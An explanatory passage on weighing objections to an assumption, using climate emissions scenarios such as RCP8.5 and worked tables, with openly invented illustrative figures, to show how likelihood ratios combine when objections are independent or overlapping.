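The total chance of 4°C is the chance of each emissions path multiplied by the chance of 4°C on that path, added up over all the paths. Only the 2 per cent in the table comes from Hausfather and colleagues, and the other figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

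| Emissions path | Chance of this path | Chance of 4°C by 2100 on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like RCP8.5 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% |
| Like the new High scenario | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Like the new Medium scenario | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Lower | 29% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 3.5% |

If a critic shows that emissions like those in RCP8.5 can't happen, and their 1 per cent probability moves to the High path, the total risk falls from about 3.5 to about 2.9 per cent. The most extreme path contributed a lot relative to its probability, but most of the risk came from milder emissions combined with a sensitive climate.

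Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC now sees greater risks at any given level of warming than it used to. If the concern is damage rather than temperature, this matters because some of the harm once expected at high temperatures could come at lower ones.

If every route to an outcome depends on the same assumption, the outcome can't happen if that assumption is false. For example, an AI system can't automate a company's research if no AI can do research. An objection to such an assumption is much stronger than one that rules out a single route.

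### Several objections with one source

Critics can also multiply the likelihood ratios of their objections only if the objections are independent. Suppose an assumption starts at 10 per cent and faces three objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the objections are independent, they lower the probability to about 0.4 per cent, and the town can skip its sea wall. If all three repeat one finding, they count as one objection, which lowers the probability only to about 3.6 per cent, and the town should build the wall.

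Many objections overlap only partly, so the ratio for each new one must be calculated as if the earlier ones were already known. Suppose that slow adoption of AI by businesses has a ratio of 1/3 against a scenario, and that low revenue at AI companies would too if it were the only evidence. Once we know that businesses adopted AI slowly, low revenue is likely whether or not the scenario is right. If low revenue then has a 90 per cent chance when the scenario is wrong and a 75 per cent chance when it is right, its ratio is only 1/1.2. The two objections together have a ratio of 1/3.6 instead of 1/9.

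Undercutting objections can also be redundant. Once a critic has completely refuted an argument for an assumption, a second refutation of the same argument does not lower the assumption's probability any further.

Three of the verdicts against RCP8.5 overlap. Hausfather and Peters published the first in a 2020 comment. The 2026 paper by Van Vuuren and colleagues cites that comment for its judgement, and a month after the paper, Hausfather and Peters gave the third verdict in an essay with Forster. The two later verdicts add evidence only so far as their writers checked something new.

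The three reasons in the 2026 paper also overlap. Climate policy helped make renewables cheaper, and both the policy and the lower prices held emissions down. Anyone who already knows about the policies and prices will be less surprised by the emissions, so the emissions record adds less evidence than it would alone.

Objections that share an author can still rest on separate evidence. Justin Ritchie wrote about coal reserves with Dowlatabadi and tested scenarios against recent emissions with Pielke and Burgess. He and Hausfather also argued in 2019 that 3°C had become "business as usual". Estimates of coal in the ground and records of what people have burned since 2005 come from different measurements, and either could be wrong without the other being wrong. A critic can therefore count them as two objections, even though Ritchie worked on both.
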